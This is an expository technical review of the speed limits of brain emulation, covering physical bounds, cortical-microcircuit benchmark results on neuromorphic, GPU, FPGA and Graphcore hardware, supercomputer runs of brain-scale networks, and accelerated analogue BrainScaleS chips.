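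To reach that rate, Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" has to use all its mass as energy for computing, and its memory resembles a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even if fewer than one in ten billion operations went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit per atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Running the detailed Hodgkin-Huxley emulation at a million times real time needs about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations a second.

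These totals don't give a speed factor, because they are the same whether a few gates work fast or many work slowly. Lloyd's 10⁴⁰ operations per second are spread over 10²⁵ bits, so each bit changes 10¹⁵ times a second, the same rate at which Sandberg expects molecules to break up.

Landauer distrusted speed limits derived from rough calculations with energy and Planck's constant. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) gives a reason for caution. It describes a quantum system that can run a long series of logic gates in about the minimum time for flipping a single bit. The system is spread across many stages of the calculation at once, so it passes through only a few fully distinguishable states. Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed. A firm limit also requires assumptions about how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals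 travel.

The Bekenstein bound limits how densely information can be stored. A sphere of radius R and energy E can hold at most 4π²RE/(hc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For an object with the size and mass of a brain, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

### Density, speed and delay in very large computers

Sandberg (1999) examined what a planet-sized or larger computer could do under known physics. Packing the parts closely shortens the delays between them but makes heat harder to remove. By his calculation, a molecular computer with 10¹² bits per cubic centimetre, each erased 10¹⁵ times a second, would give off 2.8 megawatts per cubic centimetre and vaporise.

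He measures delay with the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

which is the number of cycles that pass while a signal crosses the system. For a human brain, 0.1 metres long with signals at 100 metres a second and a cycle of a millisecond, S is about 1.

One of Sandberg's imagined machines, Zeus, is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km and parts that switch in about a picosecond. A region with an S of 1 is only 0.3 mm across, while S for the whole sphere is about 40 billion. Zeus runs at 4 K and radiates 10 gigawatts into space, enough to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits a second. If each synaptic event erases 100 bits, that would be enough for 26 billion emulations at a million times real time, but each would have to fit within a tiny part of the sphere.

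Sandberg suggests that a mind could extend across a larger space if its local parts worked quickly and its higher levels slowly. An emulation has less freedom to do this because it has to preserve the relative timing of signals in the original brain.

### The gap between the limits and real hardware

According to Carlsmith, digital computers in 2020 used between 100,000 and a million times Landauer's minimum energy for each bit they erased, and experts expected progress to level off at between 1,000 and 100,000 times the minimum. At a million times real time, the emulation that erases 100 bits per synaptic event needs at least 29 watts by Landauer's limit. It would need 3 to 29 megawatts on 2020 hardware, and between 29 kilowatts and 3 megawatts on the best hardware those experts expected.

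Transmitting the spikes takes even more energy. Cannell estimates that reliable signalling through the brain's wiring would take about a watt in real time with ordinary electronic wires, or a megawatt at a million times that speed. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), conventional electronics falls so far short of the quantum limit partly because every logic gate moves millions of electrons.

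The laws of thermodynamics and quantum mechanics permit speed factors in the millions, at least for simple models. These laws alone don't determine how fast a particular design would run, because that also depends on how much energy and time its transistors, memory and wires use beyond the physical minimum.

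## Benchmark experiments on a small cortical circuit

The fastest digital simulation of a standard cortical circuit runs about 23 times faster than real time, though the laws of physics may permit speed factors in the millions. The circuit, known as the cortical microcircuit benchmark, is a model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses. Each of its four layers has a population of excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and a population of inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to fire. The neurons are connected at random, with a different connection probability for each pair of populations.

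### Why this circuit became the common test

When the model first appeared, computers needed several minutes to simulate one second of its activity. Smaller models ran faster but were less realistic. As Heittmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, the model is the smallest network in which each neuron can have a realistic number of synapses and also connect to about a tenth of its neighbours. A smaller network needs denser connections or stronger synapses to stay as active, and either change can alter how the firing of different neurons is correlated. In larger networks, the number of synapses per neuron grows only moderately, because connections become rarer with distance.

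The wiring also makes the circuit hard to run quickly. Each neuron has about 3,880 outgoing synapses. The connections are random, so a neuron's targets are scattered across the whole machine, and programmers can't keep most messages local by placing connected neurons together. The shortest delay is a single 0.1 ms time step, so the processors have to exchange spikes in every step.

A fast simulation is useful only if it is accurate. Small rounding differences soon change which neurons fire, so instead of matching individual spikes, researchers compare firing rates, the irregularity of the gaps between each neuron's spikes, and the correlations between pairs of neurons. *neuroAIx-Framework* (Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues, 2023) reports 222.5 million spikes in 15 minutes of activity on the team's machine and 221.5 million in the reference simulator, NEST. The spike counts of two random versions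 of the circuit on the same machine differed by more than that.

An emulation would have to pass a stricter test than this benchmark. Senk and colleagues cite a study in which the correlations stayed the same after modellers replaced the synaptic weights with averages. A machine could therefore pass the benchmark while losing the individual weights, which in a real brain probably store much of a person's memory.

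### Measured speeds from 2018 to 2026

The table shows results that Senk and colleagues collected, along with later ones from *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026). All the runs used 0.1 ms time steps. GPUs are graphics processors, and FPGAs are chips with reconfigurable circuits.

| Year | Machine | Speed factor | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) |
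|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 0.05 | 4,400 |
| 2018 | 12 computers with Intel CPUs | 0.41 | 9,900 |
| 2018 | One Nvidia V100 GPU | 0.54 | 470 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 600 |
| 2021 | One Nvidia Titan RTX GPU | 1.4 | not reported |
| 2021 | Two computers with AMD CPUs | 1.9 | 480 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 305 FPGAs | 4.1 | 280 |
| 2023 | One Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 3.7 | 74 |
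| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 20.4 | 48 |
| 2024 | One Intel Agilex 7 FPGA | 1.3 | 21 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore AI processors | 22.7 | 13 |

Speed rose about fiftyfold between the Intel cluster of 2018 and neuroAIx in 2023, but only 11% in the three years after that. Cheaper machines have also run faster than real time. *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026) reached a speed factor of 1.2 with two FPGAs connected in a ring.

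The University of Manchester designed SpiNNaker to simulate spiking networks in 1 ms steps. Van Albada and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, used shorter steps for the circuit and had to run it 20 times slower than real time. A year later, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, reorganised the software and ran the circuit in real time on the same type of chip. A measured speed factor therefore depends on the software written so far, and may be well below what the machine can do.

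### One simulation cycle

A simulation of the microcircuit repeats the same cycle for every 0.1 ms of biological time. Schöfmann and colleagues divide it into four phases:

1. **Update.** Each processor advances its own neurons by one step and notes which of them fire. On average about 25 neurons in the whole circuit do.
2. **Collocate.** The processor packs the identity numbers of those neurons into a compact list.
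3. **Communicate.** The processors exchange their lists.
4. **Deliver.** Each processor looks up the synapses from every neuron on the lists to its own neurons. It adds each synapse's weight to the input that the receiving neuron will get when the delay is over.

The 25 spikes cause about 96,000 synaptic events, roughly a quarter more than the 77,169 neuron updates. The synapses are also scattered through memory, so looking them up is slow. The phase that takes longest varies by machine.

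On ordinary CPUs, the bottleneck has moved from communication between computers, where the 2018 cluster lost most time, to memory. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, used newer computers with 128 processor cores each, so one computer could hold the whole circuit and run it 1.5 times faster than real time. The cores spent much of the time waiting for memory. In one test, each of the first 32 cores had a cache to itself. Adding a 33rd core, which had to share a cache, suddenly made the simulation slower.

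On SpiNNaker, delivering spikes took most of the time. Its cores run at 200 MHz, so each has 20,000 clock cycles per step in real time. Under the original software, one core updated its neurons and also processed every spike sent to them, including more than 300 extra messages per step on some cores for background input and long delays. Rhodes and colleagues gave these jobs to separate cores on the same chip. One core updated 64 neurons, at about 1 microsecond each, while three others shared the incoming spikes. Processing a spike still took at least 3.55 microseconds, and a core that ran out of time discarded the remaining spikes to stay in real time.

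Communication limited the speed of IBM's INC-3000. After each step, all 305 FPGAs sent a signal to a central one, which signaled them to continue once it had received every signal. Heittmann and colleagues measured 18 microseconds for this exchange, out of an average step of 24.6 microseconds. The exchange alone limited the machine to at most 5.6 times faster than real time. The researchers also estimated that more complex neuron equations would change its speed by only about 7%, because updating the neurons took such a small part of each step.

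Whenever a neuron fired, the INC-3000 regenerated the synapses from short random seeds instead of storing them individually, which cut the memory needed to about a seventh. This method works for random wiring but not for a brain with specific connections, and learning can't change the weights because they aren't stored.

neuroAIx avoids the central exchange. Each FPGA board waits only for the boards it is connected to, and a message can reach any board in two hops. Waiting still takes up much of the step. In a test with 25 boards and no spikes, synchronisation took about 2.1 microseconds per step, which on its own limits the speed factor to about 47. Kauth and colleagues also ran a tiny version of the circuit with only 77 neurons. On all 35 boards it reached a speed factor of 34, compared with 20 for the full circuit. On a single board, with no other boards to wait for, it reached 124.

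### The Graphcore experiment

Schöfmann and colleagues set the current record on four Bow processors, AI chips designed by Graphcore. Each processor has 1,472 cores, and each core has 624 kilobytes of its own memory. A core can read this memory in six clock cycles, while reading main memory takes hundreds. The four processors have 5,888 cores in total, so each core updates about 13 neurons and stores about 50,000 synapses. The simulation used no external memory.

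The researchers arranged the cores in a grid of 16 rows and 368 columns to avoid wasting time sending every spike to every core. The cores in a row pool the spikes of their neurons into one list. Each column handles the inputs to one group of neurons, and each core in the column stores only the synapses from neurons in one row, so a row's list only has to go to one core in each column. That core adds up the inputs its synapses deliver, and the column then sums the results of its 16 cores.

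Using 16 rows is a compromise, because fewer rows would give each core longer lists of spikes to search, while more rows would spread the synaptic events less evenly. Each core runs six threads, or streams of instructions, and the average thread handles 2.7 synaptic events per step. The researchers estimate that the busiest thread handles about 18, and all the others have to wait for it.

The researchers simulated 15 minutes of activity with three random versions of the circuit. Each run took about 40 seconds, a speed factor of 22.7, on four processors, the fewest that could hold the circuit in memory. Delivery was the slowest phase and updating the neurons the fastest. When the researchers doubled the hardware to eight processors, the speed factor fell to at most 15.6, because the extra time spent on communication exceeded the time saved on calculation.

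At a speed factor of 22.7, each 0.1 ms step takes about 4.4 microseconds, or some 8,000 clock cycles at the processors' speed of 1.85 GHz. Hanson's estimate of a million-fold speedup allowed only 50. If these processors could finish a step in 50 cycles, they would run the circuit 3,700 times faster than real time. Updating a simple neuron takes roughly 10 to 15 cycles on a desktop processor, so arithmetic for 13 neurons should account for only a small part of the 8,000. The processors spend most of the remaining cycles collecting, sending and delivering spikes, and waiting for the slowest core.

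The four processors together drew about 290 watts, or 13 nanojoules per synaptic event. That is less than a third of neuroAIx's figure, but the Graphcore measurement covers only the processors, while neuroAIx's covers whole circuit boards, on which the FPGAs used less than half of the power. Van Albada and colleagues estimate that the human brain uses between 0.00002 and 0.0008 nanojoules per event, at least 17,000 times less than the Graphcore processors.

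Emulating a human brain with 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, at 13 nanojoules each, would need 1.3 megawatts in real time. It would need 30 megawatts at 22.7 times real time, about as much as a small town, and 1.3 terawatts at a million times real time, more than a third of the electricity the world generates. These figures assume that the energy per event stays the same in a much larger machine, which is optimistic because spikes would have to travel farther.

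### Fixed costs in every step

The modelling community's next target is a speed factor of 100, which leaves 1 microsecond to compute each 0.1 ms step. Senk and colleagues point out that some common operations take longer than that, no matter how little work they involve.

A GPU runs a program as a series of kernels, small routines that thousands of its cores carry out together. Researchers measured a minimum of 2.5 microseconds to start a kernel on one Nvidia system. GeNN, the software behind the fastest GPU result in the table, starts four kernels in every step of the microcircuit. The starts alone would take at least 10 microseconds per step, which would limit the speed factor to about 10 even if the kernels themselves took no time. Merging the four kernels into one would raise the limit to about 40. A program could exceed that limit by keeping a single kernel running for many steps, but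 the cores would still have to wait for each other at every step.

Clusters of computers face a similar limit. A message takes about 5 microseconds to cross an older InfiniBand network, a type common in supercomputers, and about 0.5 microseconds to cross a modern one. At a speed factor of 100, one trip across even the modern network takes half of the time budget, not counting the time processors need to update neurons and deliver spikes. If a spike needs two trips, they take the whole budget.

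### Speed and transistor size

Senk and colleagues compared the speeds with each chip's process node, a length in nanometres that labels a generation of manufacturing technology. On CPUs and GPUs, halving this length made the simulation about four times faster. Their explanation assumes Dennard scaling, in which halving the length fits four times as many transistors into the same area without extra heat, so a program that can use them all should run four times faster.

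Machines with dedicated circuits or networks for spikes were faster than this trend predicted. SpiNNaker reached real time with 130-nanometre chips, a technology from around 2001, and neuroAIx reached a speed factor of 20 with 28-nanometre chips. If both follow the same rule of four, they should reach 100 at about 13 nanometres, a size manufacturers passed years ago. Senk and colleagues consider 100 plausible for dedicated hardware if its communication network keeps up. They think CPUs and GPUs will struggle to reach even 10 without much better algorithms.

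The condition about communication is hard to meet because smaller transistors do little to shorten the time a message spends travelling between chips. neuroAIx's 2.1 microseconds of synchronisation would rule out a speed factor of 100 even if its neuron updates and deliveries took no time. The Graphcore result is another reason for caution, because the projection from neuroAIx gives a speed factor of more than 300 for the 7-nanometre technology in Graphcore's processors, over ten times what Schöfmann and colleagues measured. Graphcore didn't design its processors for spikes, so this isn't a direct test of the projection, but it shows that small transistors and fast local memory aren't enough to reach that speed.

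Designers could reach a speed factor of 100 by putting the whole circuit on one chip with built-in spike routing, which would avoid most of these delays. BrainScaleS, an analogue system, already runs a reduced version of the circuit thousands of times faster than real time, though it can't yet hold all the synapses. The benchmark results suggest that a digital machine could run this circuit 100 times faster than real time without new physics, though the engineering would be difficult.

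### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark keeps synaptic weights fixed, so it doesn't test plasticity. To change a weight, a machine has to track recent activity on both sides of the synapse and write the new value to memory. This extra work lengthens what is already the slowest phase on several of these machines. neuroAIx and the Graphcore program store every weight individually, so programmers could add it, but the published speeds don't include plasticity.

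The neurons are also about as simple as spiking neurons can be, and exact integration makes them quick to update. Heittmann and colleagues estimate that more complex equations would barely slow the INC-3000, but their estimate is for single-compartment neurons, and the machine spends 18 microseconds per step on synchronisation. At a speed factor of 100, with hundreds of compartments per neuron and steps of 0.025 ms, the update could easily become the slowest phase.

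About half of the synapses onto the circuit's neurons come from outside it, from neighbouring cortex and more distant regions. The model replaces these inputs with random spikes or a constant current. Both of the fastest machines used the constant current, which takes almost no computation. In a whole-brain emulation, other parts of the machine would have to send these inputs as actual spikes and deliver them on time. This would roughly double the number of synapses to handle for each neuron and add much longer routes.

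A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as the benchmark. Storing its 100 trillion synapses in the same way would take about 1.3 million Graphcore processors, and going from four processors to eight already slowed the simulation. But that test divided a fixed circuit among more processors, whereas a larger brain would keep each processor fully loaded. Kauth and colleagues tested the second case, known as weak scaling, on neuroAIx. With about 1,900 neurons per board, the speed factor stayed near 20 from 4 boards to 30. But neuroAIx sends every spike to every board, so the number of messages each board receives grows with the size of the brain. The group had already proposed a communication network that sends spikes only where they are needed, but 30 boards are too few to show whether such a machine could keep its speed at whole-brain scale.

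## Supercomputer runs of networks the size of whole brains

Large networks run far more slowly than the small cortical circuit. The circuit's record speed is about 23 times real time. The marmoset brain model reached only 0.12 times real time with OACM, the rollback program by Feng, Zeng and colleagues. The other large runs with a known speed were even slower.

| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware | Speed factor |
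|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point neurons | 14,012 GPUs | about 0.01 |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | many compartments | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | 0.03 |
| Macaque visual cortex (2025) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | point neurons | 32 GPUs | 0.07 |
| Test network of 128 areas (2026) | 16.6 million | 100 billion | fire at fixed intervals | 128 nodes of SuperMUC-NG | 0.04 to 0.06 |
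| Marmoset brain, OACM (2026) | 9.7 million | 37 billion | point neurons | 174 nodes | 0.12 |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point neurons | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | not stated |

### Monkey and mouse cortex

The macaque model covers one square millimetre in each of 32 areas of the visual cortex. The areas average about 130,000 neurons each and are layered like the benchmark circuit. About a third of all synapses connect different areas. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) reports a run of the model on 32 Nvidia V100 GPUs, one per area, because a V100's memory can hold only one area. Simulating one second of activity took 15 seconds on average.

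A single V100 had taken about 1.9 seconds to simulate each second of the benchmark circuit's activity. In the macaque run, each GPU had less than twice as many neurons and about two and a half times as many synapses, but simulating a second took eight times as long. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different programs and the macaque model had bursts of synchronous firing.

Better software has made the macaque model faster on the same hardware. *Continuous benchmarking* (Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the simulator NEST on the German supercomputer JURECA-DC. The newer version ran the model 37% faster, largely because the threads within each node stopped less often to wait for one another.

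The mouse cortex run used far more detailed neurons. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the American and Japanese team modelled 86 connected regions and the branches of each neuron. The website of Neulite, the team's simulator, calls the neurons "perisomatic", meaning that only the part around the cell body has active ion channels. Simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds, according to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*.

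Each of Fugaku's nodes has 48 cores, so the run had about seven million cores for nine million neurons. Hanson argues that an emulation can be sped up cheaply as long as each circuit can take on fewer neurons. The mouse run already had nearly one core per neuron, so it had little room left to speed up this way, but it was still 32 times slower than real time. To go much faster, the team would need faster cores, several cores per neuron or more efficient software. The software may have room to improve, because the run performed an estimated 7.3 quadrillion operations a second, less than 2% of what Fugaku can do.

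### Networks with tens of billions of neurons

In 2022 Japanese researchers simulated 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses on Fugaku, covering the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum. The RIKEN Center for Computational Science's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) calls this the first simulation on a human scale.

The Digital Brain, a Chinese platform described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), simulated 86 billion neurons. Its developers based the network on a person's brain scans and adjusted it to reproduce the activity that scans show when a person is at rest. To reduce traffic between GPUs, the platform routes spikes in two stages. The developers reported that simulating a second of activity took roughly one to two minutes, depending on how often the neurons fired. Golosio and colleagues note that the platform doesn't store information about individual synapses.

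CerebroSim has twice as many synapses as the Digital Brain. Its main computation took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues don't state how much biological time this covered, so the speed factor is unknown. If the run covered one second of activity, the speed factor was about 0.0003. To match real time, the run would have had to cover about 48 minutes of activity.

Golosio and colleagues estimate that JUPITER, a German supercomputer with thousands of GPUs, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex. They have not simulated a network of that size, although Futurism reported the estimate as a demonstration. The largest network they simulated had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. For larger networks, they had four processes on a single node each build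 the share it would hold in the full network, without simulating any activity. This test measures memory use and set-up time, but not simulation speed.

### High efficiency at low speed

Reports of large runs often emphasize scaling efficiency over speed. CerebroSim's weak-scaling efficiency was 91%, or 77% including the time to set up and finish the run. RIKEN's simulator also takes nearly the same time when the network and the machine grow together. Such figures compare a program's performance on many nodes with its performance on fewer, so a slow program can score very well.

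Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) simulated a human-sized cerebellum of 68 billion neurons on all 82,944 nodes of the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor. Weak scaling was good, but each second of simulated activity took 578 seconds to run.

Slow calculation can even raise efficiency, meaning the share of time spent calculating. If each node calculates for 10 ms per time step and then waits 0.5 ms for messages, it spends about 95% of its time calculating. If new processors calculate ten times faster and the wait stays the same, that share drops to 67%, although the simulation runs seven times faster.

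The largest runs are slow partly because researchers put as many neurons on the machines as will fit. The Digital Brain had about 6 million neurons per GPU, and CerebroSim had 4.7 million per node, while the record run of the cortical circuit had only 19,000 per chip. Spreading a human-sized network over more hardware would speed it up, but only until strong scaling levels off.

### Where strong scaling levels off

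CerebroSim's designers tried to delay that point by sending messages while the processors calculate. Spikes in their model are due an average of about 76 time steps after they are fired, and at most 354. In each step, the program first sends the spikes that can't wait, then uses the remaining time to send later ones early.

Most messages are also very small, averaging 357 bytes. Sending each one separately would use only about 4% of a network link's capacity. CerebroSim combines messages going in the same direction and passes them through other nodes, which sort and forward them. Feng and colleagues found that these methods made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version using standard operations for exchanging data among all nodes.

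With this kind of overlap, the time for one step is roughly

step time ≈ max(calculation time, time for messages that can wait) + time for urgent messages

Doubling the number of nodes halves the calculation time. Each step then takes almost half as long, provided that calculation still takes longer than sending the messages that aren't needed immediately. Beyond that point, the messages determine the step time, and adding nodes doesn't speed them up proportionally.

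The half-brain model reached this point between 9,216 and 18,432 nodes, where its efficiency fell from 93% to 71%. The whole-brain model was still 94% efficient on 18,432 nodes because each node had twice as many neurons to update, which left more time for messages to arrive.

The number of nodes seems to affect efficiency in itself, apart from the amount of calculation each node does. A quarter of the brain on 9,216 nodes gives each node 2.3 million neurons, the same as half the brain on 18,432 nodes. Yet the quarter-brain model had an efficiency of 90% after a sixteenfold increase in nodes. The two models' percentages have different starting points, so they aren't strictly comparable. When more nodes share a network, each neuron's targets are spread over more of them, so the same spikes require more messages.

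Overlap also becomes less useful as an emulation speeds up. Some spikes in CerebroSim are due after a single step. In the best routing layout the team tested, a message may need three hops, which take at least 3.2 microseconds on LineShine. If a step is 0.1 ms, these spikes would limit the speed factor to about 31 even if calculation took no time.

### Waiting for the slowest node

When NEST simulates the macaque model on a supercomputer, much of the time counted as communication is spent waiting for the slowest node. All nodes exchange spikes at the same moment, so every node that finishes its calculations early has to wait. Lober and colleagues measured how long the supercomputer SuperMUC-NG takes to exchange messages of the same size outside a simulation. The exchange took much less time than communication did in the simulation, and waiting accounted for most of the difference. Researchers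 had long attributed slow communication to the network between the nodes.

Their statistical model shows why this wait grows with the machine. Suppose that the time a node needs for one step varies randomly around an average μ with a standard deviation σ. If the times follow a normal distribution, the average time until the slowest node finishes is

time per step = μ + ξσ

where ξ depends on the number of nodes. It is about 2.6 for 128 nodes and about 4 for 18,432. The more nodes there are, the likelier it is that at least one of them is unusually slow.

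Less frequent exchanges reduce the wait, because a node that is slow in one step may be fast in the next. Over D steps the average time grows to Dμ, but the standard deviation grows only to √D × σ. The total waiting time therefore falls by a factor of √D. With D = 10, the predicted reduction is 68%.

The lookahead between nodes, which is the shortest delay on any connection between them, determines how often they have to exchange spikes. NEST normally assigns neurons to nodes in turn, so every node has neurons from every area. The shortest delay within an area is 0.1 ms, so all nodes have to communicate every 0.1 ms of simulated time. Lober and colleagues instead put each area on its own node. Connections between areas had delays of at least 1 ms, so the nodes needed to exchange spikes only once every ten steps. In between, each node delivered spikes only within its own area.

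On the test network of 128 equal areas, the time needed to simulate one second of activity fell from 22.7 to 15.7 seconds, which raised the speed factor from 0.044 to 0.064. Waiting time fell by 48% and data transfer time by 76%, because a few large messages travel more efficiently than many small ones. Delivering spikes to neurons also took 25% less time, because more of each neuron's targets were now on the same node and the processor could read their synapses from memory in longer unbroken runs.

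Waiting time fell by less than the predicted 68% because the delays weren't independent. Some nodes stayed slow for thousands of steps in a row, so their slow steps weren't offset by fast ones. The longest single step took 18 ms, more than ten times the average. Lober and colleagues didn't find the cause of the slow steps, but neural activity can't explain them, since the neurons in this network fire at fixed intervals whatever input they receive.

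In the new arrangement, each node was calculating for about 13 of the 15.7 seconds, so eliminating all waiting and data transfer would have raised the speed factor only to about 0.08. Exchanging spikes even less often wouldn't have helped much either. In a test with 64 areas, most of the gain came from lengthening the interval between exchanges from one step to five, and lengthening it beyond ten steps gained almost nothing.

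The real macaque model benefited less consistently, because its areas differ in size and activity. Area V2 produces 68% more spikes than average. On SuperMUC-NG, the node with V2 took 24% longer per step than the average node, and the other nodes had to wait for it. The new method was about as fast as the old one on that machine. On JURECA-DC, whose nodes have more and newer cores, the node with V2 took only 7% longer and the model ran 42% faster. Lober and colleagues suggest dividing large areas among several nodes, which would exchange spikes with each other every 0.1 ms and with the rest of the machine every 1 ms.

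An emulation could use the same method, since signals take longer to travel between distant parts of a brain. But Lober and colleagues set the 1 ms minimum themselves by removing shorter delays between areas from the model, and saw no noticeable change in its activity. A faithful emulation would have to keep the original brain's delays, and a few fast connections between neighbouring areas could force more frequent exchanges.

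### From large networks to an emulation

The human-sized runs show that existing supercomputers can update 86 billion point neurons and transmit their spikes, but not that they could do so for a particular person's brain. Like the INC-3000, CerebroSim regenerates its random synapses whenever it needs them, which an emulation couldn't do. In a test on a small part of the model, storing the synapses instead took about three times as much memory, even with a compressed index.

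Neither CerebroSim nor the mouse cortex model includes plasticity. Adding it would mainly increase the computation needed for spike delivery, which already takes up most of the calculation time in Lober and colleagues' simulations.

Agreement with brain scans is weak evidence that a model is an emulation. Each point in a scan averages the activity of a great many neurons over seconds, so networks with very different wiring can produce similar scans. The Digital Brain matches scans of the resting brain closely, but this doesn't show that it has anyone's memories. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the output of spiking simulations generally still doesn't match scans well.

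Most of these runs had thousands or millions of neurons per processor, so their low speeds aren't a physical limit. The mouse cortex run is more informative about detailed emulation on general-purpose hardware, because it had almost one core per neuron. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons by CerebroSim's count, and simulating it with as many cores per neuron as the mouse run would take about 1,600 machines the size of Fugaku. Even if communication caused no further delay, the simulation would run 32 times slower than real time.

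## Measurements on accelerated analogue chips

The digital simulations described so far all calculate each neuron's voltage. An analogue chip instead has a separate electronic circuit for each neuron. The circuit's voltage obeys the same equation as the neuron's, so it changes continuously rather than in time steps.

The best-known accelerated analogue machines are BrainScaleS-1 and BrainScaleS-2, developed at Heidelberg University. BrainScaleS-1 runs about 10,000 times faster than real time and BrainScaleS-2 about 1,000 times, compared with 23 times for the fastest digital simulation of the cortical microcircuit. But the BrainScaleS machines have reached these speeds only with networks much smaller than the microcircuit.

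### A neuron made of transistors

In electrical terms, the leaky integrate-and-fire equation is

C dV/dt = −g (V − V_leak) + I

The membrane's time constant τ is its capacitance C divided by its conductance g, which measures how easily charge leaks away. Engineers can therefore make a neuron circuit faster with a smaller capacitor, a larger conductance or both.

| Part of the model | In a neuron | On the chip |
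|---|---|---|
| Voltage V | across the cell membrane | across a capacitor |
| Capacitance C | 100 picofarads | 2.36 picofarads |
| Conductance g | 10 nanosiemens, through ion channels | 236 nanosiemens, through transistors |
| Time constant τ = C/g | 10 ms | 10 microseconds |
| Input I | current through synapses | current from synapse circuits |
| Spike | ion channels open | a comparator sends a digital pulse and resets the capacitor |

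Aamir, Stradmann and colleagues (2018) describe a BrainScaleS-2 prototype chip in *An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array for a Large Scale Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Architecture*. Its neurons have about 42 times less capacitance than a biological neuron and about 24 times more conductance, so they run 1,000 times faster. They sent the same 640 input spikes to one of the chip's neurons and to a software model, and the two fired at similar times. Their voltages typically differed by 45 millivolts, while the firing threshold was 270 millivolts above rest.

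The neuron's other time constants have to shrink by the same factor. In this test the synaptic input faded over 1.5 microseconds and the refractory period lasted 2 microseconds, corresponding to 1.5 and 2 milliseconds in biology.

Accelerated analogue chips are fast partly because of design choices made for other reasons. As *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) explains, the BrainScaleS engineers used small capacitors to fit more circuits on a wafer. They also ran the transistors above their threshold voltage, where currents are larger, to make the circuits more precise. To run in real time with the same capacitor, a neuron circuit would need a conductance a thousand times smaller, and the resulting tiny currents would be hard to control.

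Only the neurons and synapses are analogue. Spikes travel between them as digital addresses, as Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020) describe in *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*. Each synapse circuit stores a weight and the address of the neuron that sends it input. When that address arrives, the synapse sends a current pulse that lasts about 4 nanoseconds and has a height proportional to the weight. The pulse drains a small capacitor, which then recovers over several microseconds, much as the input from a biological synapse fades over several milliseconds.

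All the circuits work at once, so a larger network runs at the same speed, provided there are enough circuits and spikes arrive on time. Schemmel and colleagues can also join several circuits to represent a neuron's branches, each branch with its own voltage. This more detailed neuron takes up more of the chip but, unlike in a digital simulation, runs no slower.

### Experiments at 10,000 and 1,000 times real time

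BrainScaleS-1 occupies a whole silicon wafer, 20 cm across, with 384 connected chips containing about 200,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapse circuits. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) ran a reduced cortical microcircuit with 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses. The run covered more than a year of biological time in 53 minutes, and the microcircuit's activity remained stable. At the digital record speed, a year would take 16 days.

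Short runs benefit much less. Loading the network onto the wafer took about a minute. After that, changing the inputs or weights and running 10 seconds of biological activity took about 10 seconds, of which the activity took one millisecond, so the effective speed factor was about 1. With the same overhead, a biological day would take about 19 seconds, for an effective speed factor of roughly 4,600. An emulation that ran continuously would have this delay only at the start.

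Accelerated chips could also greatly shorten long learning experiments. In *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, Vogginger, Thanasoulis and colleagues (2026) consider a network that learns to recognise a pattern in the spikes of 1,000 input neurons. Learning takes 2,000 seconds of biological time, which the wafer could run in 0.2 seconds. They calculated the 0.2 seconds from the wafer's speed and tested only the communication links.

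BrainScaleS-2 is more flexible. Each chip has 512 neuron circuits, 131,072 synapse circuits and two small digital processors that can change the weights during a run. *Brain-Inspired Hardware for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports the first learning experiments in which an accelerated analogue network and its whole learning loop ran on one chip, at 1,000 times real time.

The digital processors can also be too slow. Atoui, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware*, implemented a model of how a synapse stabilises a memory over several hours. At a speed factor of 1,000, eight hours would take 29 seconds. An analogue circuit tracked the calcium level that drives changes in the synapse's weight, and a digital processor calculated the weight. Earlier simulations of the model had used time steps of 0.2 ms, which become 0.2 microseconds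 on the chip, too short for the processor. Atoui and colleagues found that the model still behaved correctly with steps of up to 100 microseconds, though steps under 50 microseconds were preferable.

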